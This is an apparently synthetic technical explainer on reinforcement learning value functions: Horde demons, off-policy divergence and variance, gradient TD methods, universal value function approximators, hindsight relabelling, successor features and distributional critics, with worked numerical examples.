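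A poor prediction can also harm other predictions that use it as input. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski tested this in *What's a good prediction?* (2020), using a walled pen in Minecraft. One demon predicted whether the agent would touch something if it reached out, and two more used its output to predict touch after a turn to the left or right. When the first demon had a single constant feature, it could only track touch, yet it scored better than a proper prediction on a standard measure of learning error. The two demons that relied on it then predicted walls in the wrong places, though their own error scores were only slightly worse.

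Kearney and colleagues suggest looking at the learning process as well. If each feature has its own adaptive step size, a useful feature should end up with a large weight and a small step size, so they divide the weight's magnitude by the step size. This ratio separated the good predictions from the bad ones in Minecraft. But they had built the bad prediction to be obviously inadequate, so the test doesn't show that the ratio would detect a subtler failure.

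In *Making Meaning* (2019), Kearney and Oxton object that GVFs lack generality and so have no meaning independent of other processes. They think an agent might supply what is missing by using its predictions to build a model of the environment. This objection matters less to an engineer than the one about tracking, because a collision prediction that rises only on impact could pass an accuracy test and still give a robot no time to brake.

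## How stable and how expensive is it to learn many value functions from one stream of behaviour?

In 2011, Sutton and colleagues trained at most eight Horde demons at once. A robot that predicts every sensor reading under several policies needs hundreds. Memory and computing time grow steadily with the number of demons. But a demon whose target policy differs from the robot's behaviour can fail even when it runs alone, because its estimates may vary wildly or grow without limit.

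### Why can an estimate grow without limit?

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, which always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both states have a value of 0. The discount is 0.99. The critic has a single weight, θ, and its estimates are θ for state 1 and 2θ for state 2. It can represent the correct values exactly by setting θ to 0.

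If θ starts at 1, an update at state 1 moves the estimate there from 1 towards a target of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to 1.098. This also raises the estimate for state 2 to 2.196, so the next target for state 1 is higher still. An update at state 2 lowers θ by only 0.4%, because the estimate there is 2θ and the target is 1.98θ, so it takes 24 of these updates to cancel one update at state 1.

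An agent that follows the policy visits state 1 once and then stays in state 2, so θ falls towards 0. But if exploration keeps returning the agent to state 1, and the critic learns equally often from both states, θ reaches about 7,700 after 100 updates from each state.

This growth is called divergence, and here it has three causes. Function approximation ties the two estimates together, so raising one raises the other. Bootstrapping uses an estimate to compute the target. Off-policy data contain state 1 far more often than the policy would visit it. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad. With a table, the estimate for state 2 would shrink to 0 by itself and the estimate for state 1 would follow. With Monte Carlo updates, every target would be the true return, 0.

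*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an older counterexample, which Baird published in 1995. Five outer states all lead to one inner state, and the weights grow without bound if the data cover all six states evenly. The survey contrasts this with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that combined bootstrapping with function approximation but learnt from its own play. It concludes that any two of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data are safe together. That is too strong for neural networks, because *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) lists non-linear function approximation as a known cause of divergence, separate from off-policy data.

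Divergence is possible but unusual. *Prediction in Intelligence* (Rafiee, Ghiassian and colleagues, 2019) notes that Q-learning remains popular with function approximation partly because it rarely diverges in practice. Some variants are also provably stable. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) discusses one that limits the size of the estimates and bootstraps from a target network, a copy of the critic that changes only occasionally.

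### How rare matches get enormous weights

Horde's demons correct for the robot's behaviour with the importance-sampling ratio, ρ = π/b. If a robot picks one of five actions at random and the target policy always drives forward, the ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5 when the robot drives forward and 0 when it does anything else.

To correct a whole sequence of actions, the learner multiplies the ratios. Ten forward steps in a row have a weight of 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million, and occur with a probability of 5⁻¹⁰. Every other sequence of ten actions has a weight of 0. The average weight is 1, so the estimate is correct on average, but the standard deviation of the weight is about 3,125. In a million ten-step sequences, there is a 90% chance that none consists entirely of forward steps and the estimate is 0. If exactly one does, the estimate is almost ten times too large.

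Several adjustments reduce this variance:

- A learner can multiply each reward only by the ratios up to that reward, as Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, explain. The reward for the first forward step then has a weight of 5 instead of 9.8 million.
- Discounting shrinks the later terms, which have the largest weights. Jain, Hanna and Precup (2024), in *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations*, prove that the variance stays finite if the average squared ratio is below 1/γ² in every state. With five equally likely actions the average squared ratio is 5, so the guarantee covers only discounts below 0.447. If the robot drives forward 90% of the time, it covers discounts up to about 0.949.
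- Bootstrapping replaces the rest of the sequence with an estimate, so the learner needs fewer ratios. But bootstrapping is also one of the three causes of divergence.

A designer can also cap the ratios, but this changes which policy the value describes. Suppose the target policy goes left 90% of the time and the behaviour policy goes left 10% of the time. The ratios are 9 for left and 0.11 for right. With a cap of 1, left gets a weight of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and right gets 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.1, so the learner estimates the value of going left half the time. As Goodall and colleagues describe, capping the ratio on the temporal-difference error moves the learnt value to somewhere between the values of the two policies. An observer therefore can't tell from the target policy alone which future behaviour the value assumes.

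### How a second set of weights restores convergence

Horde's GQ(λ) is a gradient temporal-difference method. These methods account for the way updating the weights also moves the target. They minimise the projected Bellman error, which measures the part of the average temporal-difference error that the critic's features can represent.

The two-state example shows the effect of the correction. Suppose every update comes from state 1, the worst case. The temporal-difference error is 1.98θ − θ = 0.98θ. A second weight, w, learns to predict this error, and the updates are

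θ ← θ + α(0.98θ − 1.98w)

w ← w + α_w(0.98θ − w)

While w is 0, θ gets the ordinary update and grows. Once w reaches 0.98θ, the correction is 1.98 × 0.98θ = 1.94θ, about twice the ordinary term. With α at 0.1, θ then shrinks by almost 10% per update.

The correction works only if w adapts quickly enough. With α at 0.1 and a second step size α_w of 0.2, θ goes to 0. With α_w at 0.05, w adapts too slowly and θ swings ever more widely between positive and negative values. Convergence proofs for these methods therefore assume conditions on the step sizes, and designers have to choose two step sizes instead of one.

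### 795 predictions on a laptop

In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2018, first appeared in 2012), White, Modayil and Sutton tested whether one robot could learn hundreds of off-policy predictions in real time. They used GTD(λ), a gradient method with eligibility traces. The robot moved around a pen two metres square, and ten times a second it chose whether to drive forward, reverse, turn left, turn right or stop.

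The 795 predictions covered every combination of 53 sensors, five policies and three discounts (0, 0.5 and 0.8). Each policy always repeated a single action. All the learners used the same 6,065 binary features, of which 457 were active at any time, and the same step sizes.

The whole cycle took 45 ms on a dual-core laptop, less than half of the 100 ms available. Each learner stores its main weights, its second weights and its trace, so 795 learners store 3 × 6,065 × 795 numbers, or about 14.5 million. At 8 bytes each, that is 116 MB. Learners with the same policy and discount could share a trace, because a trace depends on the policy, the discount and the features but not on the sensor. This would replace the 795 traces with 15 and cut the total to about 9.7 million numbers.

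The robot repeated its last action half the time and otherwise chose at random, which made long matches far more common than in the 5¹⁰ example. After one forward step, the chance of another was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the ratios account for the previous action, ten forward steps in a row have a weight of 5 × (1/0.6)⁹, about 496.

About every five seconds, White and colleagues interrupted the robot to test its predictions. They had it follow one of the five policies for five seconds and compared the sensor readings with the learners' predictions. They divided the squared error by the variance of the returns, so always predicting the average return would score 1. After 7.3 hours, the average score over all the questions was below 1, and none of the predictions had diverged.

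Earlier runs with a larger main step size and a smaller second step size diverged. So the settings still had to be chosen carefully despite the algorithm's convergence guarantee, though one choice worked for all 795 predictions.

On-policy learning with the same features was easier. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, had a robot follow the walls of its pen and learn 2,160 predictions about its own behaviour. They used ordinary temporal-difference learning and had no convergence problems. Each cycle took 55 ms on a similar laptop, and the program used 400 MB of memory. All 2,160 learners could use every step, whereas in the off-policy experiment only the 159 learners whose policy matched the robot's latest action, a fifth of the total, updated.

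### How can a robot check predictions about policies it never follows?

The test runs took up half of the robot's time, and testing more policies would have required more runs. With a discount of 0.95, a single accurate test takes over 30 seconds, so testing 1,000 policies once each would take more than eight hours.

White and colleagues replaced the tests with a running estimate of the projected Bellman error. At each step, the learner multiplies the temporal-difference error by the inner product of the trace and the second weights, then updates a running average of the result. The learner already stores the second weights, so the estimate adds only one stored number per prediction. In the two-state example, the temporal-difference error is 0.98θ and w approaches 0.98θ, so their product approaches (0.98θ)², which is the projected Bellman error.

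In a simulated chain of seven states, the estimate closely followed the true projected error, even though the target policy moved right 95% of the time and the behaviour policy only 20%. On the robot, the researchers erased the main weights of 265 predictions partway through a six-hour run. The estimate and the test scores both responded, but the estimate responded more slowly because the second weights still held their old values.

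The estimate can also make a bad prediction look good, though test runs would reveal the error. It starts at 0 because w starts at 0, so an untrained learner appears perfect. It also ignores any error that the features can't represent. Suppose a sensor alternates between 0 and 1, and a learner with one constant feature predicts the next reading. Its best prediction is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5, but the positive and negative errors cancel, so the projected error is 0.

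White and colleagues then trained 1,000 predictions, each about a different randomly generated policy, for seven hours. Each cycle took 85 ms on a four-core desktop computer, and the estimated errors fell. This was good evidence that the computation scales, but probably an easy test of off-policy learning. Each policy had a weight for every combination of 6,065 features and five actions, or 30,325 weights in total. The researchers set only 60 of these to random values between 0 and 1 and left the rest at 0. With 457 features active at a time, an average of 4.5 non-zero weights affected each decision, so most of the policies would have been fairly close to choosing among the five actions at random.

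*Introspective Agents* (Sherstan, White and colleagues, 2016) proposes using additional general value functions to check existing ones. These would predict how large a prediction's errors will be, how much its returns vary and how often the agent visits each state. In the paper's example, a robot often visits one corner of a small grid, but its prediction of a wall's colour stays poor because the colour keeps changing. The prediction would look reliable from the visit count but not from the expected error. Each extra measure needs its own learner, so these checks add to the computation and memory needed to learn many predictions.

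### Which methods work best on real robots?

Rafiee and colleagues compared several off-policy methods on two kinds of robot. They tested ordinary methods, gradient methods and emphatic temporal-difference learning, which restores convergence by changing how much each update counts and needs only one set of weights.

In the simplest task, a motor swung between two angles, and the learner predicted how soon it would reach a third angle. The behaviour policy matched the target policy's action 90% of the time. Over 30 runs, emphatic methods learnt faster and reached a much lower error than the other methods.

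In the second task, a small wheeled robot used 50 pixels from its camera to predict whether it would soon bump into something if it kept driving forward. It drove forward 90% of the time and otherwise turned left. All the methods ended with similar errors, though a gradient method had slightly lower error, and the original emphatic method needed much smaller step sizes. The behaviour policies in the two tasks departed from their target policies equally often, but crossing the pen took longer than moving the motor, so a departure was more likely to interrupt it. At ten steps a second, the robot had a 4% chance of driving forward for three seconds without a turn.

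The third task was to turn towards a charging station as quickly as possible. Q-learning and Greedy-GQ, a related gradient-based method, both learnt to turn the right way. Greedy-GQ learnt faster and varied less between runs, though there were only four runs.

Rafiee and colleagues conclude that emphatic methods do better when behaviour is close to the target policy and gradient methods do better when it is more random, but two prediction tasks are weak evidence for a general rule. Each task had only one general value function, learnt from recorded data, so the study compares the methods' stability but doesn't test learning many predictions at once. They calculated that a full comparison of Greedy-GQ's settings in the charging task would have needed 4,608 test runs, so they picked one promising setting for each method instead.

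### Neural networks share more than features

Each of Horde's linear demons has its own weights, so updating one can't worsen another's prediction. A neural network learns its features, so if the predictions are separate heads on shared layers, each head's update changes the features the others use. This can help related predictions, but it also causes the conflicts between outputs that MacGlashan and colleagues reduced with CAGrad.

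Sharing layers saves memory. With 512 shared features, 795 heads need about 408,000 weights, plus those in the shared layers, compared with 4.8 million main weights for the linear learners. Eligibility traces can cancel this saving, because each prediction has its own error and its own gradient with respect to the shared weights, and so needs its own trace over those layers. If the shared layers had a million weights, the traces would need 795 million entries.

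Elelimy and colleagues extended gradient methods with multi-step updates to neural networks. A second network replaces the second set of weights and predicts the critic's temporal-difference error. Their preferred version, TDRC(λ), also pulls the second network's weights towards zero, which keeps the correction small. The critic can either learn from stored sequences or use traces to update after every step.

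They put the first form into PPO and compared it with ordinary PPO on four simulated bodies, with 30 runs each. This gradient version did clearly better on Ant and HalfCheetah, did about the same on Walker and Hopper, and ran at the same speed. However, the researchers tuned its settings for these tasks and left PPO at its defaults, which probably favoured their method. They applied the second form to Q-learning, and it beat two other methods that learn without stored experience on all five games in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

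These results make gradient corrections look practical for neural networks, but they don't address the variance problem. The PPO version uses on-policy sequences, partly because importance-sampling ratios can add a lot of variance. The Q-learning version resets its traces whenever the agent explores. Elelimy and colleagues also say nobody has yet proved that TDRC(λ) converges with neural networks.

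### Choosing behaviour that serves many predictions

A behaviour policy that differs from the target policy can also reduce variance, as *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes. Suppose a target policy takes a risky shortcut on 1% of trips, and the reward is −100 for the shortcut and 0 otherwise. The policy's value is −1, and if the agent follows it, the returns have a variance of 99. If the agent takes the shortcut half the time instead, each shortcut has an importance-sampling ratio of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and contributes −2 to the estimate. The average is still −1, but the variance falls to 1.

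Goodall and colleagues train such a behaviour policy alongside the target policy. With it, PPO and another established method learnt at least as well as before, and often better. This required two additional Q-networks and more settings to tune. However, their behaviour policy serves only one target policy, and an agent that spends half its time on the shortcut learns less about everything else.

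Jain and colleagues choose one behaviour policy for many general value functions. Their method, GVFExplorer, estimates how much the return varies for each prediction after each action. It then picks actions with probabilities

μ(a|s) ∝ √(Σᵢ πᵢ(a|s)²Mᵢ(s, a))

where πᵢ is the target policy of prediction i and Mᵢ is the variance of its return. Suppose one prediction is about always going left, with a variance of 9, and another is about always going right, with a variance of 1. The square roots are 3 and 1, so the agent goes left 75% of the time. After 100 tries, the expected squared errors add up to 9/75 + 1/25 = 0.16, compared with 9/50 + 1/50 = 0.20 if the agent had split its tries equally.

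Jain and colleagues compared GVFExplorer with alternating between the target policies, acting at random and several other schemes. GVFExplorer had lower average errors in small grids, including one with 40 predictions, and in two simulated walking bodies with two predictions each. The 40 predictions came from combining four policies with ten signals, so that experiment tested many predictions but only a few policies. The method needs a second network to estimate the variances, which adds computing time. Jain and colleagues also warn that it could spend too much of its exploration on a signal with a much larger range than the others.

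One stream of data can serve more policies when they are more alike. *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that with a suitable behaviour policy, the number of samples needn't grow with the number of target policies, provided the policies are similar enough. This is impossible if the target policies all take different actions in every state, because each step can match only one of them.

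### Component values avoid most of the mismatch

Splitting an agent's own value into components takes fewer computing resources than learning the same number of unrelated predictions. The comparison below assumes linear features and one discount for all components.

| Cost | Predictions about many policies | Component values under the agent's own policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One set per prediction, two with a gradient method | One set per component |
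| Traces | One per combination of policy and discount | One for all the components |
| Variance from importance-sampling ratios | Grows as the policies differ more from the behaviour | None if the agent learns only from its current policy |
| Checking accuracy | Test runs or an indirect estimate | Compare with the returns that the agent actually receives |

The memory for weights grows with the number of values in both columns. The variance comes from the difference between the target policy and the behaviour policy, not from the number of values, so a single prediction about a policy that rarely matches the robot's behaviour can be harder to learn than a thousand predictions about what the robot is already doing.

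Component values can still have some mismatch. SAC-D, MacGlashan and colleagues' robot controller, learns from stored experience that older versions of its policy produced. An ordinary critic trained on this experience has the same mismatch, and splitting the value doesn't add to it because all the components share a target policy. Maximising each component separately does add to it, because each component then has its own target policy, while the data come from a policy that pursues every component at once.

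## Can one network hold the values of every goal?

Horde trains a separate demon for every prediction, so a robot that might have to reach any of 10,000 positions would need 10,000 demons. These demons would learn much of the same information, because two neighbouring positions are usually about equally easy to reach from elsewhere. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the separate demons with one network that takes both the state and the goal as inputs.

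A universal value function approximator (UVFA) is a learnt function V(s, g) that estimates the value of state s for goal g. In the simplest version, each goal is a state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering g and 0 otherwise, and the prediction ends at g. The target policy is the best policy for reaching g, so it changes with the goal.

In the key-and-door maze, with a discount of 0.9 and no energy penalty, the correct values are:

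| From | Key | Door | Treasure | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| K | – | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |

The coin is worth 0 from K and D because the agent can't turn back.

### Filling in a table of states and goals

An agent in a large environment never sees most combinations of state and goal. Schaul and colleagues estimate the missing values in two stages.

The first stage factorises the table by finding a short list of numbers, or vector, for each state and each goal. Multiplying a state's vector by a goal's vector entry by entry and adding up the results gives the value of that state for that goal. For S, K, the door and the treasure, one number each is enough: 0.9 for S, 1 for K, 1 for the door and 0.9 for the treasure. If the agent had never tried to reach the treasure from S, that value could still be worked out from the other three, as 0.9 × 0.9 =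 0.81. Adding the coin requires a second number in each vector, because the agent can reach the coin from S but not from K.

The second stage trains one network to turn a description of a state into that state's vector, and another to do the same for goals. Given a description of a new goal, the goal network produces a vector, and the product of that vector and a state's vector estimates the state's value for that goal. In a small grid, training in two stages was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once to match the values. In slides about the work, Schaul and colleagues put the speedup at 10 to 100 times.

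In a grid with four rooms, short vectors were enough for the agent to act optimally, but longer vectors further reduced the errors in the values. An agent can therefore act well on inaccurate values, so its success at reaching goals is only weak evidence that the values are accurate.

### How well do the values extend to unseen goals?

Schaul and colleagues scored behaviour on a scale where random actions get 0% and the best policy gets 100%. When they trained on a random half of the possible goals in a small grid, the learned values were useful for the other half. In a harder test, they trained on goals in three of the four rooms and tested on goals in the fourth. The agent scored 24%, give or take 8 points. It could do this because the state and goal networks shared layers and the training data included states in the fourth room, though never as goals.

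Those networks learnt from correct values, which a real agent doesn't have. In the next experiment, the table held values that a Horde of 12 demons had learnt from experience. The mean squared error was 0.6 on the 12 training goals and 0.4 on 25 unseen ones. The researchers call this adequate, but the correct values lie between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. Either the reported error is on another scale or the predictions are poor.

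The researchers also trained 150 demons on Ms. Pac-Man, each with the goal of eating one particular pellet, and built a UVFA from 29 of them. For five other pellets, the UVFA's value maps looked much like those of the demons trained on those pellets. This is encouraging, but they describe their tests of the resulting behaviour as preliminary and give no scores.

Agents that choose among multi-step skills as well as single actions may need a value function with more structure. In *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, Arora (2024) used separate vectors for states, goals, skills and actions. In a four-room grid, this method reached both familiar and unseen goals in fewer steps than an ordinary UVFA, and its results varied less. The comparison covered only eight goals, with ten episodes for each.

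### Learning from goals the agent reached by accident

A UVFA can also learn without a Horde, by applying Q-learning to the network directly:

Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a, g) + α[r_g + γ_g max Q(s′, a′, g)]

Here r_g is the reward for goal g, and γ_g is 0 once the agent reaches g. One step of experience can update the values of any number of goals. Schaul and colleagues found that this training easily became unstable. Slower learning sometimes helped, as did calculating the value as γ raised to the distance between the two vectors, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. With that change, the network generalised well if it trained on at least a quarter of the state-goal pairs, though the agent still didn't act optimally.

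Another obstacle is that an untrained agent almost never reaches its goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of n bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 40 bits, the row has about a trillion possible states, so the agent would probably only ever receive −1.

Their remedy is to relabel past experience:

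1. The agent tries to reach goal g and ends up somewhere else, at g′.
2. It stores each step with the original goal and the reward for g.
3. It stores the same step again with g′ as the goal, and recalculates the reward as if it had been aiming for g′ all along.
4. It trains on both copies.

In the maze, an agent that aims for the treasure but goes left gets no reward. A copy of the episode relabelled with the coin as its goal teaches the agent that going left reaches the coin. Relabelling works because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not what those actions do. It requires off-policy learning, since the agent chose the actions for a different goal. It also requires a way to find, for any given state, a goal that the state satisfies.

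A deep Q-network solved the task with up to 50 bits when it used relabelling, and up to 13 bits without it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a distant target, and pick up a box. The same actor-critic method solved none of these tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. In the pick-up task, half the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper.

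Relabelling worked best when the replacement goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight goals per step. It also helped when only one goal mattered, though even then training on many goals was faster.

Relabelling can bias the values when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and the agent tries it 100 times, aiming for each room 50 times. For goal A, the agent's memory contains the 50 attempts that aimed for A, of which 25 succeeded. It also contains relabelled copies of the 50 attempts that ended in A, all of which count as successes. That makes 75 successes in 100, so the agent learns a value of 0.75 for an action that reaches A half the time.

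### What V(s, g) records about a goal

With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, Schaul and colleagues interpret V(s, g) as the chance that an agent starting at s and aiming for g will get there, discounted for the time it takes. This single number combines how likely the agent is to reach g with how soon. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean certain arrival in three steps or an 81% chance of arriving on the next step.

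V(s, g) doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. At S, the network gives both the key and the coin a value of 1, whichever the agent is heading for. The goal is an input, so an observer has to read it from the agent's records. The training data are a poor substitute for those records, because relabelling adds goals that the agent reached by accident.

The value also doesn't show why the goal was set. In some agents, a high-level policy chooses subgoals and a low-level policy tries to reach them. The value of S for the key is 1 whether the high-level policy chose the key to get to the treasure or a user wanted only the key.

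### Successor features keep one term for each feature

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, split the value by what happens along the way. They assume that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of features:

r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

A feature φᵢ can be any measurable event, such as collecting an object. The successor feature ψᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of φᵢ if the agent takes action a and then follows policy π. It satisfies a Bellman equation in which the feature replaces the reward:

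ψᵢ(s, a) = E[φᵢ + γψᵢ(s′, π(s′))]

By the same additivity argument as for component values, the value is

Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + … + w_dψ_d(s, a)

For an agent that goes right at S, with the energy penalty back in place, the terms are:

| Feature | Expected discounted count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 0.81 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Coin | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Steps taken | 2.71 | −1 | −2.71 |
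| Door | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5.39 |

The table shows how much each feature contributes to the total of 5.39. If the designer adds a penalty of 3 for using the door, the door's contribution becomes −2.7 and the total becomes 2.69, with no further learning. A critic with only treasure, coin and energy components couldn't make this change, because none of its components tracks how often the agent uses the door.

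The features can also be the reward components, as *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) points out. The successor features are then the component values of a decomposed critic. At the other extreme, if every possible transition has its own feature, the successor features tally all the transitions the agent is expected to make, much like the tally Yau and colleagues kept.

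Barreto and colleagues also tried features that a network had learnt from earlier tasks. In a navigation test with changing rewards, agents with learnt features performed well sooner than agents with features that matched the rewards exactly. The researchers suggest that the learnt features gave a richer training signal because they were active almost everywhere. These features help the agent but not an observer, because they may not correspond to anything with a name, such as a door or a treasure.

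### When the weights change, so may the best policy

The new total of 2.69 is for an agent that keeps going right. If the treasure's weight falls from 10 to 3 instead, going right is worth 0.81 × 3 − 2.71 = −0.28 and going left is still worth 1. An agent that compares the two will switch to going left at once. In a longer maze, however, the successor features of the first step would still be based on the old choices at every later step.

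Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing the successor features of several policies. The agent uses the new weights to calculate the value of each action under each stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. They call this generalised policy improvement. If the successor features are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored one.

The researchers tested it on 250 tasks in a four-room environment, where the rewards for three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reuses old policies, and that method's return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning.

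The guarantee is weaker when the agent is compared with the best policy for the new task. The possible loss grows with the distance between the new task's weights and the closest weights the agent has trained on, and this distance is multiplied by 2/(1 − γ). With a discount γ of 0.9, that factor is 20, so a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 2 even if no feature vector is longer than 1.

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what stored policies can miss. A traveller knows the best café and the best restaurant in a city, and has one policy for going straight to each. Finding a place that is good for both takes research, which carries a small penalty. Suppose the traveller now wants coffee and food equally, with a weight of 0.71 on each. Either known place is worth 0.71, while a place that serves both well is worth 1, or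 about 0.93 after subtracting the penalty. But the traveller never does the research, because both stored policies would still go to their usual place afterwards, so it seems to have no benefit. Removing the curiosity value from a trained agent can fail in the same way.

### Separate inputs for the reward and the policy

In a UVFA, the goal input determines both the reward and the policy whose value the network estimates. Borsa and colleagues separate these with a universal successor features approximator (USFA):

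Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

Here w is the list of reward weights, and z identifies the policy by the weights for which it is best. The dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. One network learns ψ for many policies, and w enters only in the final sum. The values at S show the difference:

| Policy | If the treasure is worth 10 | If the treasure is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for a treasure worth 10 (go right) | 5.39 | −0.28 |
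| Best for a treasure worth 3 (go left) | 1 | 1 |

A UVFA that took the weights as its goal would give only the two values where the policy matches the reward, 5.39 at the top left and 1 at the bottom right. A USFA can give all four, so an observer can use it to estimate how much an agent trained for one reward would get under another.

To choose an action for new weights, the agent picks a set of policies z and applies generalised policy improvement to them. The set can include the policy for the new weights, which suits the task, but the network may estimate its successor features inaccurately because it has never trained on that policy. Or the agent can use only the policies from training, whose successor features the network estimates better but which may suit the task less well.

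Borsa and colleagues tested both choices in a three-dimensional room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. The agents trained on four tasks, each with a reward for one kind of object, and then faced new mixtures of these rewards without further learning. Some mixtures included penalties, which the agents had never experienced. USFAs did considerably better than ordinary UVFAs. The training policies worked better than the new task's own policy, and adding that policy to them sometimes lowered the score, especially on tasks with penalties. When the network was trained on a wider range of policies, the new task's own policy did almost as well, but the researchers ran this test only three times.

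A network that takes the task as an input usually assumes that similar tasks have similar values. This assumption is safer for the total value than for its parts. In the maze, the best policy at S switches from right to left when the treasure's weight falls below about 4.58. The best total barely changes, from 1.02 at a weight of 4.6 to 1 at 4.5, but the expected treasure count drops from 0.81 to 0. A network that smoothed over this drop might get the total about right and still predict a treasure count of 0.4, which is far off for both policies.

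### Values that leak through walls

In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) found a similar problem in agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded experience. In a maze, an ordinary network gave high values to states that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. If the way round takes 50 steps and the discount is 0.9, the correct value is about 0.006, but the network may give the state nearly the same value as one right beside the goal.

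The researchers swapped parts between two methods to find the cause. The leak shrank when they kept one method's training rule but replaced its ordinary network with one in which the predicted distance to a goal is never longer than the predicted distance via a stop on the way. The other method's training rule failed with an ordinary network. So the way a network represents states and goals affects which errors it makes, even with the same data.

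Their own design gives states and goals separate vectors and uses the negative distance between them as the value. This resembles the distance-based UVFA of 2015. Their full method also chooses subgoals and penalises sudden changes in value between neighbouring states. The table shows how often agents reached their goals in mazes of three sizes, averaged over three kinds of simulated body.

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
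|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no subgoals (GCIVL) | 48% | 16% | 0% |
| Ordinary network with subgoals (HIQL) | 87% | 51% | 21% |
| Full method of Kang and colleagues (LAVL) | 94% | 85% | 85% |

Part of the gain comes from subgoals, which help even with an ordinary network. In a robot-arm task with several objects, the full method succeeded 88% of the time, but it succeeded less than 20% of the time when Kang and colleagues replaced its value network with any of three other structured designs. No single structure seems to suit every task. In the hardest task, with three cubes, the full method succeeded only 11% of the time.

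### More data does not remove the errors

Giving a network more experience without changing its structure may not be enough. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained four standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps per environment, 1,000 times the usual amount. They supplied exact descriptions of the goals and removed test goals that differed too much from the training data. Even so, no method solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely at a task with eight cubes. Networks with up to 591 million parameters helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

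Park and colleagues blame the length of the tasks. Each bootstrapped target contains an error, which carries over into the next target. They isolated this effect in a simulated combination lock, where the agent must choose the correct one of two actions in every state and returns to the start after a mistake. They compared one-step updates with updates that add up 64 steps of recorded reward before bootstrapping. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, performance fell faster with one-step updates. If every bootstrap added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the error at the start of the longest lock would be about 41 with one-step updates and 0.64 with 64-step updates.

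Longer updates have their own drawback, because they include the recorded actions, which may be poor. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends an update through a recorded action only if the critic gives that action at least as high a value as the best of several likely alternatives. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) instead learns how far ahead to look and which future subgoal to pass through, then joins the values of the two parts. Both papers report better results on long tasks than methods with a fixed number of steps.

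Xu and colleagues also warn that the values of early states can be badly wrong even when the average temporal-difference error is small, so a developer who monitors only that error could miss the problem. Successor features bootstrap in the same way, so their feature counts probably accumulate similar errors, although none of these three papers tested them.

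## Does a critic that predicts the whole distribution of returns record where value comes from?

Successor features, like almost every output described so far, are averages. A distributional critic instead predicts how likely each possible return is. Like a decomposed critic, it has many outputs for each action, but each one describes a possible size of the total return rather than a source of reward.

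Suppose the treasure room in the key-and-door maze is empty on half of the agent's trips, and the agent can't tell in advance. The return from D is then 9 or −1, and the return from K is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 or −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. An ordinary critic learns the average for K, 2.6, which is a return the agent never gets. DeepMind (2017) calls this an "unrealisable average". A distributional critic gives 7.1 and −1.9 a 50% probability each.

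### One update, in two versions

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) writes the Bellman equation in terms of random returns instead of their averages. If Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in state s, then Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R + γZ(S′, A′), where the reward R, the next state S′ and the next action A′ are all random.

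Their agent, C51, has 51 fixed return sizes and learns a probability for each. A small version for the maze could use the 13 whole numbers from −2 to 10. When the agent goes from K to D, the update works like this:

1. Take the predicted distribution at D, which is 9 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply the sizes by the discount, which gives 8.1 and −0.9.
3. Add the reward of −1, which gives 7.1 and −1.9.
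4. Neither number is on the list, so share each probability between the two nearest sizes. The 50% for 7.1 becomes 45% for 7 and 5% for 8. The 50% for −1.9 becomes 45% for −2 and 5% for −1.

The critic then moves its probabilities for K towards these targets. Their average is still 2.6.

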